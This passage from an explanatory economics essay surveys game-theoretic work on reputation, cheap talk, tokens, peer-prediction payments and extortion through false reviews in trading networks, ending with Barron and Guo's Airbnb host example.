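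Cheap talk can't achieve this. Bob can tell Carol the same things after cheating Ann as he would after treating her well. He can collect 2.4 from cheating Ann and go on trading with Carol, which is worth 2 including today's trade. His total is 4.4, compared with 4 if he deals honestly with both. More rounds of messages or a more detailed code wouldn't help, because Bob can always imitate the messages of an honest middleman.

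### How tokens work

Wolitzky's solution is to give the traders tokens, which they can pass on or keep but cannot counterfeit. Bob can claim anything in words, but he can only understate how many tokens he has, by handing over fewer. In this respect tokens are like verifiable evidence, but they carry much less information because they are identical and blank.

In a simple example, Ann gives Bob a token whenever he deals honestly with her, and Carol deals with Bob only if he first gives her a token. If Bob cheats Ann, he gets no token to give Carol, so she won't deal with him. Wolitzky compares such a token to a dollar bill. The arrangement works for the same reason that the apple seller labels the box. Carol knows that an honest Bob would have a token to give her, so she assumes he cheated when he doesn't produce one.

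Wolitzky needs a more complicated procedure to cover networks of any shape, and in it the number of tokens represents what happened. The traders first tell one another how the latest deals went. Ann then sends a number of tokens through Bob to Carol, who checks whether it matches what Bob has told her. If it does, Carol adds the same number and sends the larger pile back through Bob. If Ann counts the correct number, she sends a large final transfer through Bob to Carol, who returns it the same way. If Bob has cheated Ann, she sends nothing. Bob has no tokens of his own to replace the missing transfer, so Carol stops cooperating with him as well.

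In this procedure the amounts halve each period. This keeps Ann and Carol from running out, and helps stop Bob from saving tokens in one period to fake a transfer in a later one. Wolitzky proves that, with tokens, traders on any connected network can achieve every outcome they could achieve if everyone saw every deal. The proof assumes that each pair can break off cooperation in a way that neither partner could improve on alone, and that leaves each as badly off as the other could make them.

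The result fails if Carol can't work out how many tokens Bob ought to have. If Bob might have started with a secret stock, he can cheat Ann and pay Carol out of that stock. He can start with tokens if everyone knows how many, because the others can then require him to hand them over at the outset. The result also fails if tokens can't be divided and nobody issues new ones. At some point Carol's stock reaches its highest level. From then on Bob never has to give her more tokens than she gives him, so he doesn't need Ann's tokens and can cheat Ann.

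Dye's objection applies again if Carol doesn't know who deals with whom. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a coin toss decides whether Bob has any dealings with Ann, and Carol doesn't see the result. If Bob does deal with Ann, he can give up 1 in each period to provide her with a benefit of 1. He and Carol earn 3 each if they coordinate well and 1 each if they coordinate badly. If Carol knew about Ann, she could threaten to coordinate badly unless Bob gave Ann the benefit, leaving him with 2 per period. Since she doesn't know, he can behave as he would if he had never met Ann, giving her nothing and earning 3. Carol can't hold the lack of a token against him, because he might have had nobody to get one from.

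In this example, public cheap talk would solve the problem that private tokens can't, even though the tokens are unforgeable and the statements can't be proved. If Ann and Bob had to announce to everyone whether they dealt with each other, and the traders fell back on the worse outcome whenever the two disagreed, both could be induced to tell the truth.

### Networks without a gatekeeper

Tokens are unnecessary if news can always travel around a dishonest trader. Wolitzky proves that cheap talk does as well as public information whenever the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one trader leaves the others connected. If the network is not 2-connected, cheap talk fails in some games, such as the one with Bob in the middle.

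After each round of trade, the traders tell their neighbours what they have seen and what they have heard from others. Every piece of news reaches every trader by at least two separate routes, so if someone lies, some trader eventually receives both the false version and the true one. That trader raises an alarm, which spreads through the network and ends cooperation everywhere. The prospect of this collapse keeps traders from lying.

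The original triangle, in which Ann, Bob and Carol all deal with one another, is 2-connected, so Wolitzky's result seems to clash with Ali and Miller's. Bare talk is enough in Wolitzky's model, but even proof is not enough in Ali and Miller's. The results differ mainly because Wolitzky's traders all deal in every period and then report at known times, so each trader knows which reports are due and treats a missing one as a breach. Ali and Miller's traders meet at random and in private, so Carol never knows that a report is due.

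The punishments also differ: Wolitzky's alarm ends trade between innocent partners, whereas ostracism is meant to preserve it. In the triangle, as with simultaneous announcements, Ann admits to cheating Bob only because she expects him to report her.

*Robust communication on networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020) also shows the importance of having two routes. In its model, a single sender wants to get a message to a distant receiver through middlemen who may tamper with it. The message gets through reliably if and only if two paths with no middleman in common connect the sender and the receiver. If at most one person breaks the rules at a time, a message that arrives along both paths at once must be correct.

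Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, uses a similar method to show how players in a network can punish only the guilty. A folk theorem describes what very patient players can sustain. Benso's covers every feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. The players see only what their neighbours do and can talk only to their neighbours. Renault and Tomala had shown that such a theorem can fail if the network is not 2-connected. Benso proves that 2-connectedness is also enough for any number of players, provided that they can be rewarded and punished individually.

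When a player cheats, the neighbours spread the cheat's name, everyone punishes that player for a time, and those who punished then receive a reward. The reward gives players a motive to accuse innocent neighbours. To prevent this, each message carries a random number that only the sender's neighbours receive. If the sender lies, any neighbour who knows it passes this number on as a warning, which travels round the network the other way. A distant player believes an accusation only after hearing it many times from the same neighbour without receiving a warning with the matching number from someone else. Benso proves that no player ever believes a false accusation under this protocol, even though the messages are pure cheap talk.

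By Benso's formula, this checking can take up to 120 periods to show everyone in a ring of ten players who cheated, and a punishment that far off deters only very patient players. The folk theorem doesn't answer Ali and Miller's question of what traders with limited patience can achieve.

Benso's players also have more witnesses than Bob does. All of a player's neighbours see what that player does, while Carol sees nothing of what Ann does to Bob. The protocol assumes that at most one player lies at a time, but a cheat and a victim who cover up a deal together are two liars. Benso conjectures that a network could cope with several simultaneous liars if it had more separate routes between its members. Extra routes would not help Carol if only Ann and Bob knew about the deal and both preferred to hide it.

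## Third view: claims without proof suffice when the speaker gains nothing by lying

Bob hides what Ann did to him because the truth would make Carol trust him less. Public lists of meetings and tokens address this by showing when he has kept silent. Another solution is to arrange trade so that nobody needs to trust him. If Bob pays before he receives anything, a seller can safely deal with him whatever has happened to him elsewhere, so he loses nothing by naming the sellers who cheated him. Ali and Miller proved in 2022 that, under this arrangement, claims without proof support as much trade as a rule forcing everyone to tell the truth about others.

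### When buyers pay first

Suppose now that Ann is one of several sellers, and that Bob and Carol are two of the buyers. Each buyer meets each seller privately at random times, and buyers also meet one another to talk. When Bob and Ann trade, he pays before she delivers, so only Ann can gain by cheating.

In Ali and Miller's equilibrium, Bob pays the agreed price to sellers he believes innocent and nothing to sellers he believes guilty. He tells everyone he meets which sellers have cheated. An innocent seller delivers in full to any buyer who has paid, even one who has lied in the past. What Bob says therefore doesn't change how he is treated in any later deal, so he gains nothing by lying.

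A seller who already has Bob's money doesn't need to consider how much future trade he could still lose. There is also no need for anyone to monitor the buyers who monitor the sellers.

Once Ann has cheated one buyer, she cheats every other buyer who hasn't heard. Before that, she stayed honest because a victim could spread the news. When some buyers already know, another victim adds fewer new listeners, so she has less to lose by cheating again. The buyers are therefore right to shun her. Because they shun only her, a few sellers who always cheat don't spoil trade for the rest.

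### How much trade bare claims support

Suppose a seller produces goods at cost c and sells them at price p to a buyer who values them at q. Ali and Miller measure how much trade an arrangement supports by the highest ratio of cost to value, c/q, at which sellers stay honest. The ratio rises with the size of the trade, so a higher maximum means the arrangement supports larger trades.

If only her victim would punish her, Ann saves c by taking Bob's money and delivering nothing, and she loses her future profits from him:

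c ≤ λ(p − c)/r

Bob will pay at most q, and at that price the condition becomes c/q ≤ λ/(r + λ). This ceiling on c/q is 0.5 when λ = r. The ceiling is the same when the seller delivers first and only the buyer is tempted to cheat. When both sides choose simultaneously, each needs a margin to stay honest, so the ceiling is the square of λ/(r + λ), or 0.25. Moving in turn therefore doubles the ceiling when λ = r, even without gossip.

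With B buyers who pass on news, Ann has more to lose, though she may manage to cheat some of them before they hear. Let v be her chance of doing this to any particular buyer, reduced to allow for the delay. At a price of q, she stays honest if:

q + (B − 1)qv ≤ (q − c) + Bλ(q − c)/r

The left side is what she takes from Bob today and can expect to take from the others later. The right side is her profit from honest dealing with everyone. Rearranging gives the ceiling:

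c/q = [Bλ − (B − 1)rv]/(r + Bλ)

Suppose there are ten buyers and λ = r. If news spreads instantly, v is zero and the ceiling is 10/11, or about 0.91. If buyers never talked, Ann could cheat each of them in turn, so v would be one half and the ceiling would fall back to 0.5. An intermediate case is that only buyers pass on news, and any two of them meet as often as a buyer meets a seller. After cheating Bob, Ann can then expect to cheat about two of the other nine buyers before they hear about it, and the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.76.

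| Arrangement, with λ = r | Highest ratio of cost to value | Highest cost of goods worth $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides choose at once, and only the victim punishes | 0.25 | $25 |
| One side moves first, and only the victim punishes | 0.50 | $50 |
| Ten buyers pay first and pass on news when they meet | 0.76 | $76 |
| Ten buyers pay first and hear all news at once | 0.91 | $91 |

These prices leave the buyers no gain from trade. That simplifies the arithmetic, but the buyers only need to earn the same amount whatever they report. If they paid 90 percent of what the goods were worth, the ceiling with instant news would fall from $91 to about $82.

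Proof would not raise any of these ceilings, because the buyers already tell the truth. When both sides could gain by cheating, permanent ostracism did no better than bilateral enforcement, even with proof. In this model, the order of payment and delivery therefore matters more than whether people can prove what happened.

Traders can sometimes get the same benefit by having courts enforce one side of the bargain. Ali and Miller give the example of franchising, where contracts regulate the franchisee's conduct in detail and the franchisor's hardly at all. The franchisees then have little opportunity to cheat, so they can report honestly on how the franchisor behaves, which makes gossip about the franchisor more useful.

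### Where the result stops

The result fails if the same people both buy and sell. Suppose Bob buys cloth from Ann and sells coats to Carol. Carol pays him first, so she needs to know how much future business he would lose by cheating her. If he reveals that many of his other partners are cheats, she learns that he has less to lose. He would do better to hide this and take her money, as he did in the original example. Merchants who all buy from and sell to one another would have this problem even if every buyer paid in advance.

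Competition among sellers also weakens the result. In the arrangement that spreads news fastest, sellers report on other sellers, and a seller who would gain Ann's customers can't be trusted to report on her honestly. Ali and Miller suggest relying on buyers alone, which slows the news and lowers the ceiling. But buyers can also be competitors. If Bob and Carol own rival shops and both buy from Ann, Bob might be glad to see Ann cheat Carol.

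Ali and Miller also assume that reporting is free and safe. If it takes time, or if Ann can retaliate, Bob will keep quiet unless he gets something in return. They point to work by Chassang and Padró i Miquel on ways to obscure the link between an informant's report and the action that follows, so that Ann can't be sure who reported her. They also note that a buyer may extort better terms by threatening to make a false report.

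The weakest part of the argument is that Bob has no more reason to tell the truth than to lie. He would do equally well by saying nothing or by accusing sellers at random, and if Carol expected that, she would ignore him. A form that takes five minutes to fill in would keep him silent, and a small grudge might lead him to make a false accusation. A flat fee for each report would make up for his time, but he would earn it whether or not the report was true.

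### Reports that do not affect the reporter

The same principle had already appeared in work on cartels. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, consider firms that have agreed to keep prices high but can't see one another's discounts. Each firm sees only its own sales, which might fall because a rival cut its price or because customers are buying less. Kandori and Matsushima construct equilibria in which the firms voluntarily report what they observe, and prove that very patient firms can then sustain cooperation.

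Suppose that in a cartel of three firms, the first firm's report can lead to punishment of the second. If the punishment is a fine paid to the first firm, that firm has a reason to accuse the second falsely. If the punishment is a price war that hurts everybody, the first firm has a reason to keep quiet. If the fine goes to the third firm instead, the first neither gains nor loses from the verdict and can report honestly. The third firm must then have no say in the verdict, since it would collect the money.

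This is harder to arrange in a market where traders meet in private. Aoyagi (2005) points out that Kandori and Matsushima assume all players report publicly and at the same time. Cartel members might report that way at a public meeting, but Bob and Carol do not when they talk by chance.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies Kandori and Matsushima's theorem to companies that have agreed to tell one another about their computer security breaches. Each company benefits from what the others disclose but would rather hide its own breaches, because news of them can lower its share price and drive away customers. Suppose ten companies each gain 1 from every other company's disclosure and lose 5 by disclosing their own breaches. If all disclose, each ends up with 9 − 5 = 4. A company that hides its breaches while the rest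 disclose gets 9, and if all hide, each gets 0.

The companies can't prove that a rival has hidden a breach, but each can form an imperfect opinion about whether it has. Naghizadeh and Liu show that if the companies can share these opinions through a common platform, sufficiently patient ones can sustain full disclosure. This requires them to be honest about both their own breaches and their opinions of one another. The threat of future punishment has to keep them honest about their breaches, because disclosure is costly. Honest opinions are easier to obtain, because the arrangement can ensure that the opinions a company gives don't affect its own future.

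### Blacklists in a large population

Cheap talk can also make cooperation possible when some people will cheat whatever the consequences. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) study a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each member has a small chance of being a "bad type" who always cheats. Members recognise one another and are patient, but rarely meet the same partner twice.

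Cooperation collapses if traders can't talk to each other. Earlier models relied on contagion, in which anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone else. If 1 percent of a million traders always cheat, those 10,000 set off contagion at once. Honest traders therefore need to punish cheaters individually, so strangers must learn who has cheated.

Traders who can't talk can send information only by cooperating or cheating, which conveys just one yes-or-no answer per meeting. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that sending useful information about N people then takes a number of periods proportional to N. Traders who can talk can pass on a whole list of cheats in one meeting. The number of people who know a piece of news roughly doubles each period at first, so the time it takes to reach everyone grows only with the logarithm of N. At that rate, news reaches a million traders in about 20 periods. Someone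 who plans 1,000 periods ahead would worry about a punishment that comes after 20 periods but not after a million.

In the simplest version, each trader keeps a blacklist, shares it before every deal and cheats anyone on it. A cheat who refuses to pass on the bad news about themselves barely slows the spread of that news. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that for this to work, traders must be able to convey something like a separate verdict on each member of a sizeable share of the population, so a general warning that some traders cheat would not be enough.

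The simple version is only approximately an equilibrium, for much the same reason that Bob deceived Carol. If Bob's blacklist grows until he believes that Carol is the only other honest trader left, he will expect to hardly ever meet her again, so he should cheat her now. This is very unlikely to happen, but Carol might worry that Bob believes it, and Bob might worry that she does. Such doubts can undo cooperation even when many traders are honest.

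Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this by having traders cooperate only after they learn that enough of the others are honest. A trader whom bad luck kept from learning this can be excused for cheating, because the people the trader met can later pool what they know and confirm the excuse. These people report honestly because their own future payoffs are the same whether the others excuse or punish the trader. Sugaya and Wolitzky credit this device to Kandori and Matsushima and, separately, to Compte.

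Both partners in the prisoner's dilemma could gain by cheating, but this result is consistent with Ali and Miller's because Sugaya and Wolitzky let the traders become extremely patient as the population grows and allow much more complicated plans than permanent ostracism. Sugaya and Wolitzky also assume that bad types are selfish and choose their words to get others to cooperate with them. The result would be harder to prove if bad types lied just to cause harm.

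### Paying buyers by comparing their reports

All these arrangements remove the reasons to lie, but they leave the reporter indifferent between lying and telling the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows how a website could give buyers a reason to report honestly, even though it can't check what they say. The method, peer prediction, pays each buyer according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

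Suppose Ann is equally likely to be a good seller, who delivers well 90 percent of the time, or a bad seller, who does so 40 percent of the time. Before anyone buys from her, the chance that a delivery goes well is 65 percent. If Bob's delivery goes badly, the chance that she is a good seller falls from one half to one seventh. The chance that another buyer has a good experience is then:

(1/7) × 0.9 + (6/7) × 0.4 ≈ 0.47

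If Bob's delivery had gone well, the same calculation would give about 0.75. He only has to say whether it went well, and the website turns his answer into a forecast. It then compares the forecast with another buyer's report and gives Bob a score:

1 − (outcome − forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 if the other buyer reports a good delivery and 0 otherwise. This is a quadratic scoring rule, one of several "proper" rules, under which a forecaster expects the highest score by giving their true forecast. If Bob has had a bad delivery and the other buyer is honest, a truthful report gives him the correct forecast of 0.47. If he lies, the website uses 0.75, and his expected score falls by the square of the difference, which is about 0.075.

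Now suppose Ann offers Bob $1 to say that all went well. The website can offset the bribe by paying about $13.25 per point, since 13.25 × 0.075 is about $1. It doesn't have to pay this much for every report. It can subtract any amount that depends only on what the other buyer says, because Bob has no influence over that. The smallest payments that keep the same incentives, without ever charging Bob, are:

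| Bob's report | Other buyer reports a good delivery | Other buyer reports a bad delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Good delivery | $2.85 | $0 |
| Bad delivery | $0 | $4.43 |

After a bad delivery, Bob expects about $2.34 for telling the truth and $1.34 for lying, so the $1 bribe is just barely too small to make lying worthwhile. The website pays about $2.20 per report on average.

Paying the same amount for every match would not always lead buyers to report honestly. In Miller and colleagues' example, good sellers deliver well 85 percent of the time and bad ones 45 percent. After a bad delivery, a buyer still sees a 54 percent chance that the next buyer will report a good one. If all matches paid the same, this buyer would falsely report a good delivery. The problem is greatest for sellers with excellent records, because a disappointed buyer will assume they were unlucky. Peer prediction corrects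 this by paying more for agreement on the less likely report.

The same payments can also compensate buyers for the effort of reporting. To avoid losing money, the website can charge each buyer's payment to another buyer whose report doesn't affect the amount, just as the cartel's fine goes to a firm with no say in the verdict. If buyers report one after another, there is nobody to compare the last one with, so Miller and colleagues suggest keeping the final few reports secret until all of them are in.

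Peer prediction does require more information than Ali and Miller's buyers need. The website's operator has to know roughly how common good sellers are and how often good and bad sellers deliver well, which might be estimated from past ratings. The operator also has to guess how large a bribe might be. Bob must believe the website's calculations are right and have no private information that would give him a better forecast. For instance, if he knew the other buyer was Ann's cousin, he would expect a good report whatever his own delivery was like.

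### Agreement without information

Bob reports honestly only if he expects the other buyer to be honest too. If he expects the other buyer to report a good delivery whatever happens, he should do the same, since he would get nothing for reporting a bad one. In the example, honest buyers earn about $2.20 each on average. If they all reported good deliveries every time, they would earn $2.85 each, and if they all reported bad ones, $4.43. Always reporting good deliveries and always reporting bad ones are both equilibria, and future customers would learn nothing about Ann from the reports in either case.

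This is a general problem. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty is typically not the equilibrium that pays best. Miller and colleagues point out that if buyers fund one another's payments, the whole group can't profit from collusion, though a smaller group might. To counter collusion, they also suggest choosing whose reports to compare only after the reports are in, and looking for suspicious patterns.

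In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested what people do in practice in *Trick or Treat*. They recruited nearly 2,000 online workers to play a game about children collecting Halloween sweets. A house could be one of two types, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player privately received one sweet from the same house and reported its kind to a clown, who paid the players by comparing their claims. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds.

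In the first version, three players repeated the game for 20 rounds. Honest players could expect $0.91 each per round, while players in a group that always claimed M&M's would each get $1.50. The share of games in which all the players followed that strategy rose from 8 percent to about 46 percent. Players settled on honesty in only about 5 percent of games. When Gao and colleagues made agreement on either sweet equally profitable, players settled on gummy bears, the sweet they were slightly more likely to receive, in 36 percent of games.

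Gao and colleagues then tried to make collusion unattractive. In one version with four players, unanimous claims paid $0.15 each, while honesty paid $0.50 on average. Almost no games settled on unanimous claims, and none settled on honesty. When other people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, two thirds of them told the truth throughout.

This is strong evidence against assuming that people will choose the honest equilibrium because it seems natural, but weaker evidence that payments do more harm than good in a real market. The players on flat pay had nothing to gain by lying and couldn't see anyone else's claims. Nobody offered them a bribe or threatened to retaliate, so the experiment didn't test the problem the payments are meant to solve. It does suggest that where buyers are already indifferent, as in Ali and Miller's model, paying them to agree could make their reports worse.

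In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a kind of peer prediction that uses reports on several items. It pays raters according to how much more often they agree about the same item than about different items. With the good and bad sellers above, two honest buyers agree 67 percent of the time about the same seller and 54.5 percent of the time about different sellers, a difference of 12.5 points. Buyers who always say "good" agree 100 percent of the time in both cases, so the difference is zero and they earn nothing.

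However, buyers could agree on something other than quality. Suppose half the sellers use fancy boxes and half use plain ones, and buyers report "good" whenever the box is fancy. They will always agree about the same seller and agree half the time about different sellers, a difference of 50 percentage points. They would earn four times as much as honest buyers without opening the box. Comparing claims therefore can't ensure that buyers report what future customers want to know.

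### When the seller can treat each buyer differently

Peer prediction also assumes that Ann's quality is a fixed trait, so Bob's experience is some evidence of what happened to other buyers. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) contrasts a web service, which runs the same program for everyone, with a barber, who decides how much care to take with each customer. A bad shave may therefore be only weak evidence of how the barber treats other customers.

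Suppose everyone knows that Ann delivers well 80 percent of the time and decides independently for each buyer. Bob's forecast of another buyer's experience is then 0.8, however Ann treated him. Lying doesn't change that forecast, so it doesn't reduce his payment, no matter how large the payments are. This is a serious limitation, because the question throughout has been how to stop sellers who choose to cheat.

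Witkowski's *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* proves that truthful payment schemes are impossible in a basic setting where the seller acts strategically. They become possible if buyers think there is a small chance that the seller always cooperates. Suppose Ann has a 5 percent chance of being such a seller and otherwise delivers well 80 percent of the time. Bob then forecasts an 80 percent chance of a good delivery after a bad one and about 81 percent after a good one. That difference is enough to reward honesty in principle, but it is so small that offsetting a $1 bribe would cost about $26 per report, even with the cheapest payments that never charge the buyer.

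Jurca and Faltings instead compare the buyer's report with what the seller admits. After each deal, the website first lets Ann admit that the service failed and refund Bob. It asks for Bob's report only if she says that all went well. If he disagrees, one of them must be lying. The website can't tell which, so it penalises both. Ann gets a bad mark on her record and Bob pays a small fine.

Ann and Bob expect to deal with each other again, and Bob can take his business elsewhere, so this differs from asking them to confirm each other's story. Jurca and Faltings describe an equilibrium in which the seller always makes an effort, admits accidental failures and pays the refund. If future business is valuable enough, the seller won't risk losing a customer by cheating or by denying a failure. The website's record is then accurate without proof.

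Unfortunately, in other equilibria Ann cheats now and then and Bob puts up with it, because complaining costs him a fine and the alternatives may be worse. Suppose the service is worth $15 to him, Ann charges $10 and a completely reliable competitor charges $12. Bob would gain $3 per deal from the competitor. Leaving aside accidental failures, he does at least as well with Ann if she cheats him in no more than about 13 percent of deals. If the competitor charged only $11, his limit would be about 7 percent.

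Bob can reduce the cheating further by complaining every time Ann cheats him, despite the fines. Eventually she will conclude that he always reports the truth, and treating him well will be in her interest. Jurca and Faltings use the cost of building this reputation to set an upper bound on how many false reports the website can record in any equilibrium. The smaller the fine and the faster Ann learns, the fewer false reports Bob will tolerate. A customer who uses the same barber or delivery company for years has good reason to build such a reputation, but for a buyer who will never deal with the seller again, the fine is just a reason to keep quiet.

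## False reports and extortion: whose conduct has to be proved

A buyer who is treated the same whatever he reports has no reason to lie after a deal, but he may still gain by threatening to lie during it. Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, show that such threats can destroy all the cooperation that unproved reports make possible. Proof of what the accused did usually fails to restore that cooperation, but proof of what the accuser did can help.

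### Work, pay and a public message

In Barron and Guo's model, one long-lived trader deals with a series of others who each appear once. Suppose Ann runs a workshop and hires a new worker every period, first Bob and then Carol. Bob chooses an effort e, which costs him c(e) and is worth e to Ann. She then decides how much to pay him. Nobody else sees the effort or the payment, but Bob can post a message that all later workers will read.

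Bob gains nothing by shirking, because Ann can refuse to pay him if he doesn't work. Only Ann is tempted to cheat, and the same one-sided moral hazard made claims believable without evidence in Ali and Miller's market.

Suppose for now that nobody makes threats, and that later workers will do nothing for Ann if anyone reports that she cheated. If δ is again the weight she puts on the next period, she pays Bob only if:

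pay ≤ (e − pay) × δ/(1 − δ)

The right side is the present value of her gains from later workers. Bob works only if the pay covers his cost. When the pay equals his cost, the condition simplifies to c(e) ≤ δe.

For example, let c(e) = e²/2 and δ = 0.4. The highest effort is then 0.8, which costs Ann 0.32. She keeps 0.48 per period, and her future gains are worth 0.32 to her today, the same amount she would save by cheating Bob. An effort of 1 would be ideal, but she isn't patient enough to sustain it.

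### How a threat replaces work

Now suppose Bob can threaten Ann before she pays him. He does no work and demands 0.31. If she pays, he will post that she treated him fairly, and if she doesn't, he will post that she cheated him. A bad report would cost her 0.32, so she pays. Bob gains 0.31 for doing nothing, whereas honest work would have gained him zero, because the 0.32 in pay would only have offset 0.32 worth of effort.

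Barron and Guo define a worker's leverage as the harshest punishment he can trigger with a message. It equals Ann's future payoff after the message that is best for her, minus her future payoff after the worst one, measured in today's money. In the example, Bob's leverage is 0.32 whether he works or not, because later workers see only his message.

This implies that effort falls to zero. In any equilibrium where some worker makes an effort, Ann must pay him at least what the effort costs, and she pays only because his message could hurt her at least as much as the payment does. He could therefore skip the work and demand very slightly less, and she would strictly prefer to pay. He would save the whole cost of the effort and lose almost no pay, so he would never choose to work. This holds for every worker in every period, so Ann has no future gains to protect and won't pay anyone either.

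Greater patience doesn't help, though it is the usual remedy in repeated games. If Ann is more patient, she has more to lose from a bad report, which gives idle workers as much extra leverage over her as hard-working ones. Harsher punishments fail for the same reason.

Ann might try to defend herself by posting a reply. In an earlier draft, Barron and Guo (2019) show that this doesn't help either. If an accusation of extortion reduced her punishment, she would make it after every bad report, including the true ones.

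### Whether Bob would carry out the threat

A defender of the third view could reply that Ann should refuse to pay Bob. Once she has refused, he gains nothing by posting a lie, since he is about to leave and will never deal with her again. Barron and Guo's result depends on the assumption that he commits to his threat when he makes it. Without that assumption, the honest equilibrium still exists, with an effort of 0.8 and pay of 0.32. In that equilibrium, an idle worker posts the same thing whether or not Ann pays him, so she pays him nothing.

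Barron and Guo accept this, but they point out that Bob doesn't lose anything by carrying out his threat either, so the collapse is also an equilibrium without commitment. If workers care even slightly about keeping their word, effort falls to zero in every equilibrium. If they care slightly about telling the truth, including about their own idleness, the full 0.8 is possible again.

The same indifference weakened Ali and Miller's argument, but here a worker also has a motive to carry out threats rather than report honestly. If Ann alone knew that Bob always carries out his threats, Bob would earn more than a worker known for honesty. But he would have to hide this reputation from later workers, who would otherwise ignore his messages.

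People probably differ in how willing they are to do this, so Barron and Guo also consider a population in which a share x of workers can commit to threats and the rest report honestly. With the numbers above, their formula gives an effort of 0.8 × (1 − x) from each honest worker. If one worker in ten is an extorter, honest workers make an effort of 0.72, and the average over all workers is about 0.65. If half are extorters, these figures fall to 0.4 and 0.2. Honest workers do less because Ann expects to hand part of her future gains to extorters. She then has less to lose from a bad report, so she can't be trusted to pay as much.

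A few extorters therefore weaken a reporting system without destroying it. But their share may grow, because people willing to extort gain the most from joining a platform where unchecked reports carry heavy penalties.

### Proof that the accuser did the work

Bob has the same leverage whether or not he works, so the remedy is to make it depend on his effort. Suppose later workers can see for certain how hard he worked, and punish Ann on his word only if he did the job. If he doesn't work, he then has nothing to threaten her with. Barron and Guo prove that perfect evidence of effort restores everything that threats destroyed.

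Most checks are sometimes wrong. An idle worker who might pass the check keeps some leverage, so Ann has to pay a hard-working one more than enough to compensate him for his work. These extra payments also reduce what she expects to gain from later workers, and therefore how much she is willing to pay today.

When δ = 0.4, neither of the imperfect checks in the table below supports any effort. The table therefore uses δ = 0.8, which makes Ann more patient, and shows the best arrangement for her according to Barron and Guo's formula.

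| Check on the worker | Effort | Pay | Worker's gain | Ann's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Worker passes with a probability equal to his effort | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| The same, but one in five of those who would have failed also pass | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The workers do better under the laxer of the two imperfect checks, even though it leads to less work. Barron and Guo note that this matters when a union decides how to investigate its members' grievances. Both sides want some investigation, but the workers would like one that often finds in their favour by mistake.

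The accused also has a reason to tamper with the check. If Ann could fake evidence that Bob was idle, she could cheat him and have his complaint thrown out. Evidence of the accuser's conduct must therefore be hard for the accused to forge.

### Why a receipt usually doesn't help

Checking the person accused doesn't establish whether the accuser kept his side of the deal. If Bob says that Ann didn't pay him, a bank record could show whether she paid, but not whether he had earned the money. Bob can demand payment just as easily if he did no work, and the record would look the same.

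One way round this is for later workers to ignore what Bob says and punish Ann unless the record shows a payment of exactly 0.32. With δ = 0.4, she would also lose 0.32 from the punishment, so she is indifferent between paying and refusing. She is therefore willing to pay the workers who did the job and refuse those who didn't, which again supports an effort of 0.8.

The arrangement is fragile because it relies on Ann being exactly indifferent. She would pay everyone if the punishment were slightly harsher and nobody if it were slightly milder. When the record is also unreliable, Barron and Guo find that the arrangement supports effort only under narrow conditions. If each extra unit of pay raises the chance of a favourable record by less than the unit before, no equilibrium involves effort. Even when the conditions hold, later workers must sometimes punish Ann after she has paid in full,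 because the record wrongly suggests that she didn't.

The first view was about concealment, but the danger here is fabrication, which unforgeable evidence rules out. In Ali and Miller's 2016 model, the evidence covers the whole dealing and shows what both partners did, so an idle Bob could not use it to pass himself off as a victim. He could still do so if the evidence covered only the accused's side of the deal.

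### Partners who will meet again

Bob can extort Ann partly because he will never see her again. Suppose instead that they will do other business after this job, and that each of them gains 0.1 more if that business goes well than if it goes badly. Barron and Guo show that, if Ann is patient enough, the two can then sustain any effort up to the ideal level of 1, as long as it costs Bob no more than three times this amount, or 0.3.

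The arrangement works best when a bad public report would cost Ann 0.1. If Bob has worked hard and she refuses to pay, she loses 0.1 from his report and another 0.1 because their other business goes badly. He can therefore demand 0.2. If he has been idle, their other business goes badly only if she gives in. That would cost her 0.1, the same as the bad report she would get for refusing, so he can't extract anything. He also has to pay her 0.1 to restore good terms. Working hard therefore leaves him 0.3 better off than being idle.

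If a bad report cost Ann 0.3 instead, a hard-working Bob could demand 0.4 and an idle Bob could demand 0.2. The difference would still be 0.2, so the harsher penalty would not make Bob work harder.

This scheme requires an unusual custom, in which Ann's relationship with Bob suffers because she gave him what he asked for. Barron and Guo suggest that a firm's culture can support such customs, and describe a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, where it did not. In the 1980s, workers there used the threat of formal grievances to get away with absenteeism and drug use, and the plant closed because of its low productivity. Toyota later helped reopen it with almost the same workforce and got much better results. This suggests that management mattered more than the workers' characters, although the new managers changed many things at once.

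### The Airbnb hosts

Barron and Guo's main example comes from a journalist's 2019 investigation of a network of Airbnb hosts. The hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute, which entitled the guests to ask for refunds. They discouraged such requests by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained. In the model, the hosts are the workers, their effort is providing a good place to stay, and the guest is Ann, who needs a good record to rent from other hosts.

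The case later led to the indictment of two cousins, Shray Goel and Shaunik Raheja, which the U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles (2024) described in *2 Indicted in $8.5 Million Nationwide Airbnb/Vrbo Scam*. The indictment alleged that they and their associates took more than 10,000 bookings through Airbnb in 2018 and 2019. They allegedly listed the same property several times at different prices, kept the highest bidder and moved the other guests elsewhere, often citing plumbing problems.

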